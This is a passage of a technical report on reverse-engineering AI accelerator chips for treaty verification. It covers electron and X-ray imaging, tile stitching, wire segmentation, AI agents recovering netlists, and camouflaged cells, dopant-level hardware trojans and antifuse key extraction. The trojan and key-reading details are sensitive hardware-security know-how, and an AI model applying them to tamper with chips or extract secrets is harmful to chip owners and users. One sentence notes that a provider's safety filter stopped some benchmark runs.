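Pixel size has the strongest effect because it is squared in the formula, so doubling it cuts both the time and the data to a quarter. Shortening the dwell time or adding beams saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of data to store and process.

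The last row of the table represents an upper wiring layer, where the features are much larger. A wire 400 nanometres wide spans five pixels even when each pixel is 80 nanometres across. A laboratory could photograph the largest features with a light microscope, which is much faster but, according to Kimura and colleagues, cannot resolve anything below about 200 nanometres. The finest few layers therefore account for most of the imaging time.

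Real microscopes take longer than the formula suggests. In Asadi's timings, a tile of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels takes 6 seconds at 1 microsecond per pixel, although the dwell time adds up to only 4.2 seconds. The beam presumably uses the remaining time to move between lines and settle. In the same timings, a "130 nm" chip 1.5 millimetres square takes from one second at the coarsest settings to almost 31 days at the finest. The one-second image has pixels nearly 3 micrometres wide, far too coarse for tracing the wiring.

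A laboratory can save time by varying the settings across the die. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated hardware inspection, notes that often only part of the data from a high-resolution scan is useful, and describes a workflow with a second scan devoted to the targets of interest. For an accelerator, a quick first scan could locate the memory blocks, matrix-multiplication circuits and links to other dies, and the laboratory could then photograph one copy of each repeated block in detail. But inspectors looking for a hidden circuit could not safely skip the other copies, because someone could have altered just one of them.

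Dick James, who co-wrote the Chipworks survey of reverse engineering and later became an emeritus fellow at TechInsights, told IEEE Spectrum for *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs* that analysts can find most of a chip's standard cells, the building blocks of its design, by imaging a few small areas. They would still need images of the whole die to learn how all the cells connect.

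### Chip scanners with precise stages

An ordinary SEM cannot locate each tile on the die exactly, so it has to record generous overlaps for the software to match. Chip scanners have a more accurate stage. The German manufacturer Raith sells one that tracks its stage with laser interferometers, which measure movement by comparing reflected light waves. According to Raith's *Large-area 3D SEM imaging*, the stage positions the sample to within 1 nanometre, and the microscope produces mosaics covering square centimetres. It also corrects distortions within each tile and adjusts the focus as it scans, which keeps the image sharp when the die is not quite flat.

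Accurate positions reduce the need for overlap between images and help to align images of different layers. Lowering the overlap factor from 1.25 to 1.05 shortens a scan by only 16 per cent. The machine at Chalmers can record up to 50 million pixels a second, or one every 20 nanoseconds. At that speed, imaging one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die with 4-nanometre pixels would take about twelve days, but the images might be too noisy to use.

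Chip scanners are more flexible than the fastest microscopes. The Chalmers machine has two kinds of secondary-electron detector and a backscatter detector, and its beam voltage ranges from 1 to 30 kilovolts. A laboratory can therefore adjust it for each layer, and use finer pixels where a faster microscope's images are unclear.

### Microscopes with many beams

Multi-beam microscopes save much more time by scanning many patches at once. The ZEISS MultiSEM 706 has 91 electron beams in a hexagonal pattern. Each beam scans its own small patch, a separate detector records the electrons from that patch, and a computer combines the 91 images into one.

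The MultiSEM's shortest dwell time is 12.5 nanoseconds. With 91 beams and 4-nanometre pixels, the formula gives less than 9 seconds per square millimetre without overlap, whereas ZEISS gives just under two minutes. The longer figure is safer for planning because it probably allows for stage movements and longer dwell times. At that rate, one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die would take about 27 hours.

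A published image of a chip supports this estimate. ZEISS used the MultiSEM 706 to photograph a delayered circuit supplied by TechInsights, covering a hexagon 132 by 114 micrometres in 1.5 seconds. At that speed, the roughly 71,000 images needed to cover an 800-square-millimetre die would take 29 hours, plus time for overlaps and stage movements. One fine layer therefore takes one to two days, and thirty layers at the same resolution would take five weeks or more, excluding delayering. An experimental version with 331 beams has photographed a delayered chip even faster, collecting 1.7 billion 5-nanometre pixels in 0.6 seconds.

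These speeds apply only to fairly coarse pixels. ZEISS says the MultiSEM works at a scale of 3.5 nanometres, so the laboratory probably could not get the detail of a 1-nanometre scan just by scanning for longer. The microscope also forms images from secondary electrons, which may show less contrast between metal and insulation than backscattered electrons would.

DiBattista and colleagues' back-side delayering project offers the best public evidence of how well a multi-beam microscope can image an advanced chip. The features of their "10 nm" processor were close to the resolution limit of the ZEISS instrument, but individual vias were still distinct. The team used memory blocks to judge quality because their repeating pattern makes missing or damaged parts easy to notice.

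DiBattista and colleagues thought the uneven M2 wires were difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace with conventional software, although early attempts with artificial intelligence were more promising. Their largest published image would fit inside a single MultiSEM 706 field, so it does not show whether the focus and contrast would stay good enough over 71,000 fields. The finer wires in newer chips would leave less room for error.

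### X-ray ptychography

The main alternative is to image all the layers at once with X-rays, which pass through the wiring and can reveal it in three dimensions. This would avoid having to remove layers evenly. But no existing X-ray lens can focus finely enough to resolve the smallest structures, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024). Ptychography computes the image instead of forming it with a lens, and it also works with electrons on thin slices.

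The method requires intense, coherent X-rays, whose waves stay in step like those of a laser. They normally come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that bends the paths of electrons moving at almost the speed of light. The beam illuminates a small spot on the chip, and a detector several metres away records the pattern made as the scattered waves reinforce or cancel one another. The stage moves the chip by less than the width of the beam, so neighbouring spots overlap and each part of the chip contributes to several patterns. Software reconstructs the chip's structure from these patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

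Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017, then made little progress for several years. They discovered that the beam was wobbling slightly during each exposure, which blurred the pattern. They used a faster detector to replace each long exposure with a burst of short ones. Their software calculated the beam's position in each short exposure, then added together the exposures with matching positions. This improved the resolution to 4 nanometres, the best published for three-dimensional imaging of a chip.

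According to Physics Today (2024), the 4-nanometre image took 40 hours to record and showed the wiring and transistors in a piece of chip only a few micrometres across. At that resolution the sample has to be small because the X-rays must pass through it from the side as it turns. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which their team cut a pillar 10 micrometres wide from a "22 nm" Intel processor. Such a cut damages the rest of the chip, even though the X-rays leave the pillar's layers in place.

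A variation called laminography does not require cutting out a pillar. The researchers tilt the flat chip and rotate it about an axis perpendicular to its surface, so the X-rays never cross its full width. Levi and Aeppli report that a scan of a "16 nm" chip covered an area 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres in 60 hours. A coarser scan at 500 nanometres covered a square 0.3 millimetres wide in 30 hours. To test whether the method could detect tampering, the team altered the lowest wiring layer in a copy of the design file and compared that copy with the X-ray image, which showed an obvious discrepancy.

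Laminography still requires a laboratory to take the die out of its package and grind away most of the silicon, which is hundreds of micrometres thick in an ordinary die. Levi and Aeppli estimate that the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres. The owner is unlikely to be able to use the die afterwards. Researchers at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg likewise thinned a "40 nm" microcontroller from the back before scanning part of it (*BeST*, 2026). The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* was therefore right, in practice, that no non-destructive method can image a whole advanced chip.

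### Faster but coarser X-ray methods

Other X-ray microscopes can cover larger areas at lower resolution. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* (Nikitin, Mittone and colleagues, 2025) describes an instrument at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that captures its whole field of view at once instead of scanning it spot by spot. It produced three-dimensional images of a chip within minutes at a resolution of 50 nanometres, which is too coarse for the lowest wires but adequate for many of the upper ones.

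X-ray imaging is also possible without a synchrotron. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe converting an SEM at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology into an X-ray microscope. The electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays, which pass through the wiring to a detector outside the vacuum chamber. The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a "130 nm" chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. They estimate that two hours would have given similar quality.

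Fonseca and colleagues achieved a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, which was enough for wires 160 nanometres wide but not for those of a modern processor. They also had to thin the sample to six wiring layers and less than 9 micrometres of silicon. The instrument might suit inspectors who could not get time at a synchrotron, but only for examining upper layers or older chips.

The next table compares how long the synchrotron methods would take to cover an 800-square-millimetre die at their published speeds. The estimates ignore overlaps and assume one minute per image for the full-field microscope, whose detector covers about 43 by 32 micrometres, and a pillar 5 micrometres wide for the 4-nanometre method. The table also includes the multi-beam SEM for comparison, but its figure covers only one layer.

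| Method | Detail | Time for an 800 mm<sup>2</sup> die |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam SEM | 4 nm pixels | 27 hours per layer |
| Full-field X-ray microscope | 50 nm resolution | 1.1 years |
| Ptychographic laminography | 19 nm resolution | 4,400 years |
| Ptychography of cut pillars | 4 nm resolution | 190,000 years |

### Prospects for faster ptychography

Brighter X-ray sources should shorten these times. Physics Today reports that the upgraded Swiss synchrotron could, in theory, reduce the 40-hour measurement to one hour. Levi and Aeppli expect combined improvements to increase usable X-rays 10,000-fold. If the speed rose in proportion, laminography at 19 nanometres could cover an accelerator die in about five months. That would be slower than a multi-beam SEM working through thirty layers, but would avoid errors from delayering.

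Levi is more optimistic than this calculation, predicting in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) that laboratories could offer three-dimensional imaging below 1 nanometre as a commercial service after a few upgrades, including more intense X-rays. That may well happen for small samples, but finer resolution makes large ones slower to image. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that current methods are too slow for large-scale inspection and proposes using the layered structure of chips to collect less data and expose the sample to less radiation.

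The Swiss upgrade has taken place. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics for the rebuilt beamline but still cites a resolution of 4 nanometres as its main result on a semiconductor device. China's new High Energy Photon Source could also host this work. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution better than 8 nanometres there, but on a flat gold test pattern, which is much easier to image than the stacked wiring of a processor.

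Teams visiting a synchrotron often spend much of their limited time looking for a small feature, and an inspectorate looking for a particular circuit would have the same difficulty. Automation could make the search more efficient. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne found the boundary between two regions of a chip by examining live ptychography images and deciding where to scan next.

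For now, ptychography is best suited to checking small areas where inspectors doubt the SEM images or suspect that delayering damaged the wiring. The back-side process for 10 nm chips begins by grinding the silicon to less than 5 micrometres, which is thin enough for X-rays to pass through. A laboratory could therefore scan a few areas by laminography at that stage and then continue removing layers from the same die. The laboratory would have to limit the scanning, because Levi and Aeppli warn that too much X-ray exposure can deform the chip.

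## Turning image tiles into a circuit

A multi-beam microscope takes roughly 71,000 images of an accelerator layer, each showing only a patch of unlabelled wires. Botero, Wilson and colleagues argued in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (2020) that the volume of data from such microscopes made better automatic image analysis urgent. Software turns the images into a netlist in six steps.

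1. Stitching joins the overlapping tiles into one image of each layer.
2. Stacking aligns the layers so that every via meets the wires it connects.
3. Segmentation labels each pixel as wire, via or background.
4. Cell recognition finds the standard cells in the images of the transistors and lowest wires.
5. Tracing follows the wires and vias from one cell to the next.
6. The software writes the netlist.

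### Matching overlapping tiles

Stitching software calculates each tile's position from the strip it shares with its neighbour. The usual method, phase correlation, treats each strip as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. Shifting an image doesn't change the strength of these waves, but it moves their crests by an amount that depends on the shift. The software compares the crests in the two strips, ignores the strengths and converts the result back into an image:

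R = F<sup>-1</sup>[ F(A) × F(B)\* ÷ |F(A) × F(B)\*| ]

A and B are the two strips, and F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of each wave's phase. The resulting image R is almost blank except for one bright spike, whose position gives the shift.

*Automated Stitching for Scanning Electron Microscopy Images of Integrated Circuits* (Burian, 2022) compared six matching methods on two chips and found phase correlation the most accurate and the fastest. On sharp images of one chip's top layer, it placed all 420 pairs of tiles to within a pixel. On noisy images of the other chip, which had been partly delayered, it placed 356 of 358 pairs correctly. That count leaves out 62 pairs that Burian excluded because even a person could not tell how they fitted together. Some of these showed only parallel lines, so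 one tile could slide along the other with no visible difference.

*Stitching and registering highly multiplexed whole-slide images of tissues and tumors* points out that phase correlation returns an answer even when the overlap between tiles contains no useful information. In that case, the paper's software uses the stage position recorded by the microscope. Repeating patterns can also produce a high-scoring but wrong match. *Automated analysis of the visual properties of superconducting detectors* (2025) reports that a standard stitching program sometimes misplaced tiles showing a regular winding pattern, and that software used later in the analysis could mistake the result for a detector defect. An accelerator die is full of repeated memory cells and multiplication circuits, so inspectors could get false alarms in the same way.

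### How large an error joins the wrong wires

The tolerance for misaligned tiles depends on the wire pitch. The M0 wires on SMIC's N+3 process, for example, have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres and gaps of about 10. If a tile is less than 10 nanometres out of place across the wires, each wire still meets only its own continuation in the next tile. Beyond that, it also touches the neighbouring wire, which creates a false connection. At about 16 nanometres, which is half the pitch and about four pixels at 4 nanometres per pixel, it overlaps both wires equally, and with any larger error it overlaps the wrong wire more than the right one.

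An error of one full pitch is harder to notice because each wire lines up with its neighbour's continuation. The stitched image looks correct, but every wire that crosses the joint is connected wrongly.

*Recovery of 2D and 3D Layout Information through an Advanced Image Stitching* (Singla, Lippmann and Graeb) states that recovering chips down to "22 nm" requires perfect stitching, because any error makes the reconstruction of the circuit fail. That is slightly too strict. An error smaller than the gap between wires does no harm where two tiles meet, though small errors can add up across a die.

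### Drift across a layer

The simplest way to assemble a layer is to place one tile, add the measured shift to place the next, and continue along the row. Each new tile's position includes the errors of all the tiles before it. The table shows the drift for two kinds of error. Random errors partly cancel, so the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of joints, while the drift from a constant error grows in proportion to the number of joints.

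| Joints crossed | Random error of 4 nm per joint | Constant error of 0.2 nm per joint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | 0.2 nm |
| 16 | 16 nm | 3.2 nm |
| 100 | 40 nm | 20 nm |
| 200 | 57 nm | 40 nm |

A typical match in either column would have counted as correct in Burian's test, because a 4-nanometre error is one pixel. But a row of multi-beam images across an accelerator die has about 200 joints, and the errors accumulated across them put the tiles more than a full pitch out of place.

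Wires within the row still join correctly, because each tile fits its immediate neighbour. Errors appear where the row meets another that has drifted differently, and Burian shows an example of the image tearing along such a boundary.

Global optimisation reduces drift by using all the overlaps at once, including those between rows. *Early detection and classification of live bacteria using time-lapse coherent imaging*, which stitches photographs of Petri dishes, uses a common form of it. The software chooses the tile positions t that minimise

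Σ | t<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>AB</sub> |<sup>2</sup>

where p<sub>AB</sub> is the measured shift between tiles A and B, and the sum covers all overlapping pairs. Suppose four tiles form a square. The shifts around the square should add up to zero, but the measurements add up to 4 nanometres. Placing the tiles one after another leaves the whole 4 nanometres at the last joint, whereas least squares puts 1 nanometre at each of the four.

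Least squares works badly when one match is badly wrong. If a repeating pattern shifts a match by one 32-nanometre pitch, the same calculation puts an error of 8 nanometres on every joint in the square, including the three that were matched correctly. The software therefore has to find and discard wrong matches first. A chip scanner's precise stage makes them easier to find because it gives each tile's position independently of the neighbouring tiles.

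### Stacking the layers

Stacking tolerates less error because each via has to line up with the right wire everywhere on the die. If one layer drifts half a pitch relative to the next, the software will connect vias to the wrong wires even though each layer looks correct on its own. Analysts mark anchor points recognisable in both layers, and software stretches one image until the points coincide, as Karadağ and colleagues describe. This corrects gradual drift but can miss a sudden jump between two anchor points. Inspectors who had the declared layout file could align every tile to it instead, which would prevent drift from building up.

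### Why pixel accuracy is misleading

The next step is to mark the wires. Analysts once did this by hand on printed photographs. Later, software separated bright metal from dark background with a brightness threshold, and most recent systems use neural networks trained on hand-labelled images.

Researchers often judge these systems by the share of pixels they label correctly, but that share is a poor guide to whether the circuit is right. In a tile of a million pixels, three wrong pixels could join two wires across a 10-nanometre gap, even though 99.9997 per cent of the pixels would be correct. But software that draws every wire one pixel too narrow on each side would mislabel a large share of the image without changing any connections.

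A better measure counts electrically significant errors, which are mistakes that change the circuit. Trindade and colleagues proposed it in 2018 and distinguished four types:

- A false open breaks one wire into two.
- A false short joins two separate wires.
- A missed wire is present on the chip but absent from the software's result.
- An invented wire appears in the result but does not exist on the chip.

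Karadağ and colleagues report that few researchers have adopted this measure, which makes published accuracy figures hard to compare.

### SAMSEM

*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, March 2026) is the largest published test that uses it. The team, based in Germany and Singapore, released a system for marking metal wires on chips that were not in its training data. They started from Segment Anything Model 2, a neural network that Meta trained to outline objects in ordinary photographs and videos. Without further training, it made about 76 errors for every 100 wires on chips. The team then trained it on images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures ranging from about 200 nanometres down to 20.

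SAMSEM processes each image at two scales. One version of the network receives the whole image shrunk to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which gives it context but can merge fine wires. The other receives small patches at full detail, but it tends to mark metal that isn't there when a patch has few features. A simple rule selects the better result for each patch, or flags the patch for a person to check if both results are full of specks. Training directly penalised broken and joined wires as well as wrong pixels.

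Gehrmann and colleagues first trained the system on seven chips and tested it on other images of the same chips. It made 263 electrically significant errors on 36,413 metal lines, a rate of 0.72 per cent. The best competing system, a widely used network called U-Net, had a rate of 4.44 per cent, about six times as high, even though its pixel accuracy was almost the same (96.6 per cent, against 97.2).

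SAMSEM made 838 errors on 15,153 lines from seven chips outside its training data, an error rate of 5.53 per cent. The best earlier method that the researchers could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because that method had to work on small patches and was scored on a different set of 10,244 lines. It also had the advantage of training on unlabelled images of the same seven chips. Two other methods tested on the same full images as SAMSEM had error rates of 25 and 27 per cent, so the improvement is real.

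Twelve of the 66 images of unseen chips contained at least 392 of the 838 errors. In some of these twelve, the vias cast dark shadows over the wires or had fallen out during preparation. In others, delayering had removed the metal and left only its outline. Better sample preparation might therefore help as much as better software. People had labelled the reference images by hand, and in rare cases even they could not tell whether two wires touched.

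Training on more chips steadily reduced the errors on unseen chips, with no sign of levelling off. A final version trained on all 14 chips had an error rate of 0.62 per cent on images it had not seen, but with no chips left over, its accuracy on an unfamiliar chip could not be tested.

### What the error rate means for a large die

SAMSEM's rate is the number of errors per metal line visible in the test images. It leaves out vias, and a wire that crosses several images counts once in each. The rate is not the share of the circuit's connections that are wrong, because a connection between two gates usually runs through several lines on different layers. If a connection uses five lines and errors are independent, it has about a 96 per cent chance of being correct at an error rate of 0.72 per cent, and about a 75 per cent chance at 5.53 per cent. Real errors cluster, so more connections would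 probably be correct than this calculation suggests.

Suppose an accelerator die has ten billion metal lines. At an error rate of 0.72 per cent, the software would make 72 million errors, and at 5.53 per cent it would make 553 million. Finding and fixing them at ten seconds each would take one person about 100 working years in the first case and 770 in the second. Gehrmann and colleagues call the manual work at 5.53 per cent tolerable, which may be true for a small chip but not for an accelerator. The finest layers of a current accelerator would probably also be harder to read than anything in their dataset.

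The computing time is also considerable. SAMSEM takes 0.92 seconds to process a patch of 512 by 512 pixels on one Nvidia H100. One layer of an 800-square-millimetre die, photographed with 4-nanometre pixels, contains about 190 million such patches. Processing them all would take one H100 five and a half years, or a hundred H100s about three weeks.

Repeated circuits could make the task more manageable. If a die contains thousands of copies of a multiplication circuit, software could compare them and accept the version that most of them share. Random errors and deliberate changes to a single copy would both show up as differences, so someone would have to look at the original image to tell them apart.

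### Recognising cells and writing the netlist

To reconstruct the circuit, the software must identify the standard cells that the wires connect. Karadağ and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Template matching compares each part of the image with a library of known cells. If no library is available, an analyst or a program can build one by looking for patterns that recur across the die. The other method is to identify the individual transistors and work out each cell's function from how they are connected. In a NAND gate, for example, two transistors are connected in series between the output and ground, and two others are connected in parallel between the output and the power supply. Neither method is fully reliable, because some cells look alike but behave differently.

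The software then traces the metal from cell to cell. It might start at the output of a NAND gate, follow a via up to a wire on M1 and another via to M2, and come back down to the input of an inverter. It records all this metal as one net, with the NAND gate's output at one end and the inverter's input at the other. Repeating this for every cell produces the netlist.

The netlist can reveal some earlier mistakes. In most logic, exactly one output should drive each net. A false open often leaves an input with nothing driving it, while a false short can leave two outputs driving the same net. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that correcting some errors at this stage may be more efficient than searching for them in the images. But the check can miss a stitching error of one full pitch, because such an error swaps whole wires and may leave each net with one driver.

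At this point the analyst has what researchers call a "sea of gates", a netlist with no labels to show what any part does. Software first groups gates that probably belong together. For example, the bits of a number usually pass through similar logic and share control signals. The software then compares the groups with known circuits such as adders and multipliers. Experts still do most of the work of explaining how these parts carry out an algorithm. Almost all published analysis methods assume that the netlist contains no errors, which is unrealistic for one recovered from images.

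### AI agents that read layouts and netlists

AI agents have begun to automate this last stage. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026), a benchmark published in November by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave agents layout files with the names removed. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 received the layout of a small accelerator, with about 1,900 gates, for softmax, a calculation common in AI models. In under ten minutes, the model wrote its own program to extract the netlist, corrected an error in it and produced readable code for the circuit. The error was a missing metal layer, which the model detected because some nets had nothing driving them. The code matched the original in every one of more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

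In a second test, which was closer to an inspection, Zhou and colleagues planted eight defects in a circuit of 2,072 cells and gave the agent the specification. GPT-6.1-sol passed in two of four valid runs when it started from a layout and in three of five when it started from a netlist. Starting from the layout added only about twelve minutes to the typical run. These samples are too small to show which starting point is harder, but they suggest that extracting a netlist from a clean layout is no longer a serious obstacle. The model provider's safety filter stopped 7 of the 44 runs on this circuit, so an inspectorate would need either an arrangement with the provider or a model it could run itself.

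*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that checks its results more thoroughly. LOCA divides a netlist into pieces that each contain all the logic controlling a group of related registers. Separate agents rewrite the pieces as compact, readable code, and a mathematical checker accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that the new code behaves identically to the original piece. LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, compared with 7 of 152 attempts in which a model received the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, a typical run cost less than a dollar. The largest netlist that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, although an earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386 processor in one of two runs.

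An accelerator is many thousands of times larger, but inspectors might need to interpret only one copy of each repeated block. The quality of the input is a bigger problem. Both studies used layouts or netlists without imaging errors, and both gave the software the function of every cell. Zhou and colleagues plan a harder version in which agents must infer those functions from the transistors' shapes, but they have not yet run it. LOCA's proofs also show only that the code matches the netlist, so if the netlist contained a false short, LOCA would prove that the code matched the faulty circuit.

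### How far published research reaches

Public research on the whole chain from chip to netlist lags well behind the chips a treaty would cover. Karadağ and colleagues' review, released in March 2026, compares the process nodes studied in 40 papers on recovering circuits from chips. Most dealt with nodes between 180 and 28 nanometres. Four covered FinFET chips and none covered gate-all-around chips. Another 39 papers did not disclose the node, so the number of FinFET studies may be higher.

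The review also tested whether others could use the published work. It found 30 sets of software, images or other materials that authors had released, five of which were no longer accessible. The team could reproduce key results for only seven of the 30. The other results may still be correct, since most failures occurred because the original images, netlists or scoring tools were missing. The team got all 20 available programs to run. Researchers seldom publish chip images, partly because companies hold legal rights over their designs. Gehrmann and colleagues released their trained models but could not release the images of 13 of their 14 chips.

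The review provides little information about what private and government laboratories can do, because it excluded technical reports, non-English papers and anything that had not been peer reviewed. Researchers with defence or industry ties also released materials less often, with 10 per cent of defence-linked papers and 7 per cent of industry-linked papers, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. These laboratories may therefore be well ahead of the published work, but a lack of publications is not evidence that they can extract the circuit of a current accelerator.

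An inspectorate could not use public tools to build a working system for recovering the netlist of an advanced chip, and it would struggle to check the claims of a laboratory that uses private tools. Karadağ and colleagues note that government agencies already have this problem with their contractors and ultimately have to trust them. One solution would be a blind test, in which the inspectorate commissions a chip on a current process, keeps the layout file secret and asks each laboratory to recover the netlist. Comparing each result with the original design would give an error rate for the whole analysis, including vias, cells and stitching. No published study of an advanced chip provides this figure.

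## Structures that images cannot tell apart

A laboratory could do well in a blind test of this kind and still misread a chip whose maker wanted to mislead it. Some structures look the same under a microscope but behave differently, so software can label every pixel correctly and still produce the wrong netlist. An inverter, for example, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer passes its input unchanged. If the two look identical, mistaking one for the other still leaves every net with exactly one driver, so the usual check on the netlist finds nothing wrong.

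Much of the published work on such structures comes from researchers who want to protect designs from copying, a practice they call camouflage. Four kinds of structure matter here:

- Camouflaged cells share one appearance but can compute different functions. An analyst may see a gate that could be either a NAND or a NOR.
- Dummy contacts and vias look like vertical connections but carry no signal. (A contact joins a transistor to the lowest wires.)
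- Filler shapes are unconnected pieces of metal and unused cells that occupy empty areas and keep each layer even during manufacture. They are not meant to deceive, and tracing the wires normally shows that they lead nowhere.
- Doping differences leave the geometry unchanged. Doping adds small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, so two transistors with the same shape can behave differently.

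Camouflage adds chip area, power consumption and fabrication cost, according to *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018). Designers therefore tended to camouflage only a few cells, and an analyst could often see which ones. Shakya, Shen and colleagues (2019) proposed covert gates, which have lower overhead. These look like ordinary gates but have one or more inputs that do nothing, so an analyst who suspects their use has to doubt every gate on the chip.

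### Seeing doping with voltage contrast

Differences in doping should be the hardest to see, because even heavily doped silicon has a couple of hundred silicon atoms for each added atom. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) proposed a malicious change that alters only the doping of existing transistors. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the team tried it on the design of a random number generator from Intel processors. The team expected the altered circuit to pass a detailed optical inspection and a comparison with a trusted chip.

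*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that a scanning electron microscope (SEM) could distinguish all four combinations of doping in a test chip made in a 180 nm process, once the chip was polished down to its contacts. The method relied on passive voltage contrast, in which the microscope's own beam charges the surface. At the right beam energy, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so it becomes positively charged. Electrons from the silicon below replace some of the missing ones. The doping determines the size of the conducting region that each contact touches. A contact touching a large region receives plenty of electrons and looks bright, while one touching a small region stays positive and pulls secondary electrons back before they reach the detector, so it looks dark.

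The laboratory has to photograph the contact layer as well as the wiring, and distinguishing all four combinations required four times the magnification, which means up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 images at the lower magnification, so it would need up to about 1,230 at the higher one. If the same ratio held for an accelerator, a layer that takes a multi-beam microscope 27 hours would take 18 days. That microscope may not be able to produce finer pixels, however. The back-side process for 10 nm chips also removes much of the doping along with the fins, so checking the doping would require another die.

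### The test of dummy contacts

*Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) argued that voltage contrast might also expose dummy contacts, since they should charge differently from real ones. *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier* (2021), by Farheen, Botero and colleagues at the University of Florida, tested this on a small sample with gold contacts. The sample had two kinds of real contact, each with a matching dummy that differed only in having a thin layer of insulation inside. It also had a third kind of real contact with less conducting material attached. The team varied the beam energy from 1 to 25 kiloelectronvolts and the dwell time from 3 to 320 microseconds per pixel, and used both secondary-electron and backscatter detectors.

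The dummies and the matching real contacts overlapped heavily in brightness. Only the contacts with less material attached stood out, and only in secondary-electron images. Farheen and colleagues think that charge leaked across the thin insulation, so the dummies behaved much like real contacts. A program that sorted the contacts into two groups was right at most 74 per cent of the time and usually did little better than chance.

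The team concluded that SEM images cannot identify dummy contacts, but its results for one of the two dummy types are less clear. It rated its other classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For this dummy type, one combination of settings scored 1.0, which the team called an outlier, but at least one of the two brightness-based methods scored above 0.9 in 12 of the 15 combinations tested. The small sample for this type may explain the high scores, and no score for the other type exceeded 0.84. The team did not try deep learning because it had too few images to train on. The study is good evidence that dummy contacts are hard to recognise, but a laboratory with more samples might do better.

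Even a reliable method would be too slow for anything but small areas. The best result needed 32 microseconds per pixel. At that dwell time, with 4-nanometre pixels, a single-beam SEM would take about 51 years to image one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die, even without overlap between tiles.

### Reading stored settings

Voltage contrast has been more successful with antifuses, which many chips use to store serial numbers, keys and factory settings. An antifuse starts as an insulator and conducts permanently once a high voltage breaks through it. In modern chips the insulation is about a nanometre thick, so an ordinary SEM image does not show the break, and suppliers advertised the contents as virtually impossible to read.

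In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues read antifuses with voltage contrast in a focused ion beam (FIB) instrument, which took a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. A commercial laboratory had quoted them just over $3,000 for each transmission electron microscope (TEM) specimen, and they estimated that reading a 256-bit key by TEM would cost more than half a million dollars. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) cites university rates of $200 an hour for a FIB and $165 an hour for staff, so four hours would cost about $1,500. However, the voltage contrast method reads two neighbouring rows together and shows a 1 if either contains one.

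Commercial analysts have used the same effect for years. Krechmer, Sorkin and colleagues (2015) used it to trace connections in competitors' chips, in *Circuit Tracing on Integrated Circuit Using FIB Passive Voltage Contrast Effect*. Keeping surfaces clean is still difficult in practice, because gas molecules settle on a sample when a technician carries it through air to the microscope. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), presented in October, describes an instrument that avoids this by combining ion milling with an SEM. The instrument produced clear images of a memory sample, which is a much easier target than a whole accelerator.

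### Ordinary cells that look alike

Inspectors can face the same ambiguity on a chip with no camouflage. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues examined the standard cells of four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. They used public SEM images taken from the back, in which vias appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 copies and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair's similarity as the share of vias that match. A pair with 12 matches out of 16 scores 0.75.

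Most cells were easy to distinguish. The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and 0.50 at 28 nm. But five pairs of cells at 28 nm had exactly the same via pattern, as did one pair at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs at 28 and 90 nm have opposite functions, such as the inverter and the buffer, or XOR (which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ) and XNOR (which outputs 1 when they agree).

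The study covers only one cell library per node, so the increase at 28 nm could be specific to that library. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer processes, because tighter layouts make cells more regular. If they are right, better microscopes will not solve the problem.

They also used via positions to look for altered cells. An earlier team had planted six changes in each of the same four chips for a public experiment in 2023. The new method flags a cell if its vias fit another cell type clearly better than the type in the layout file. The table compares the two teams' results.

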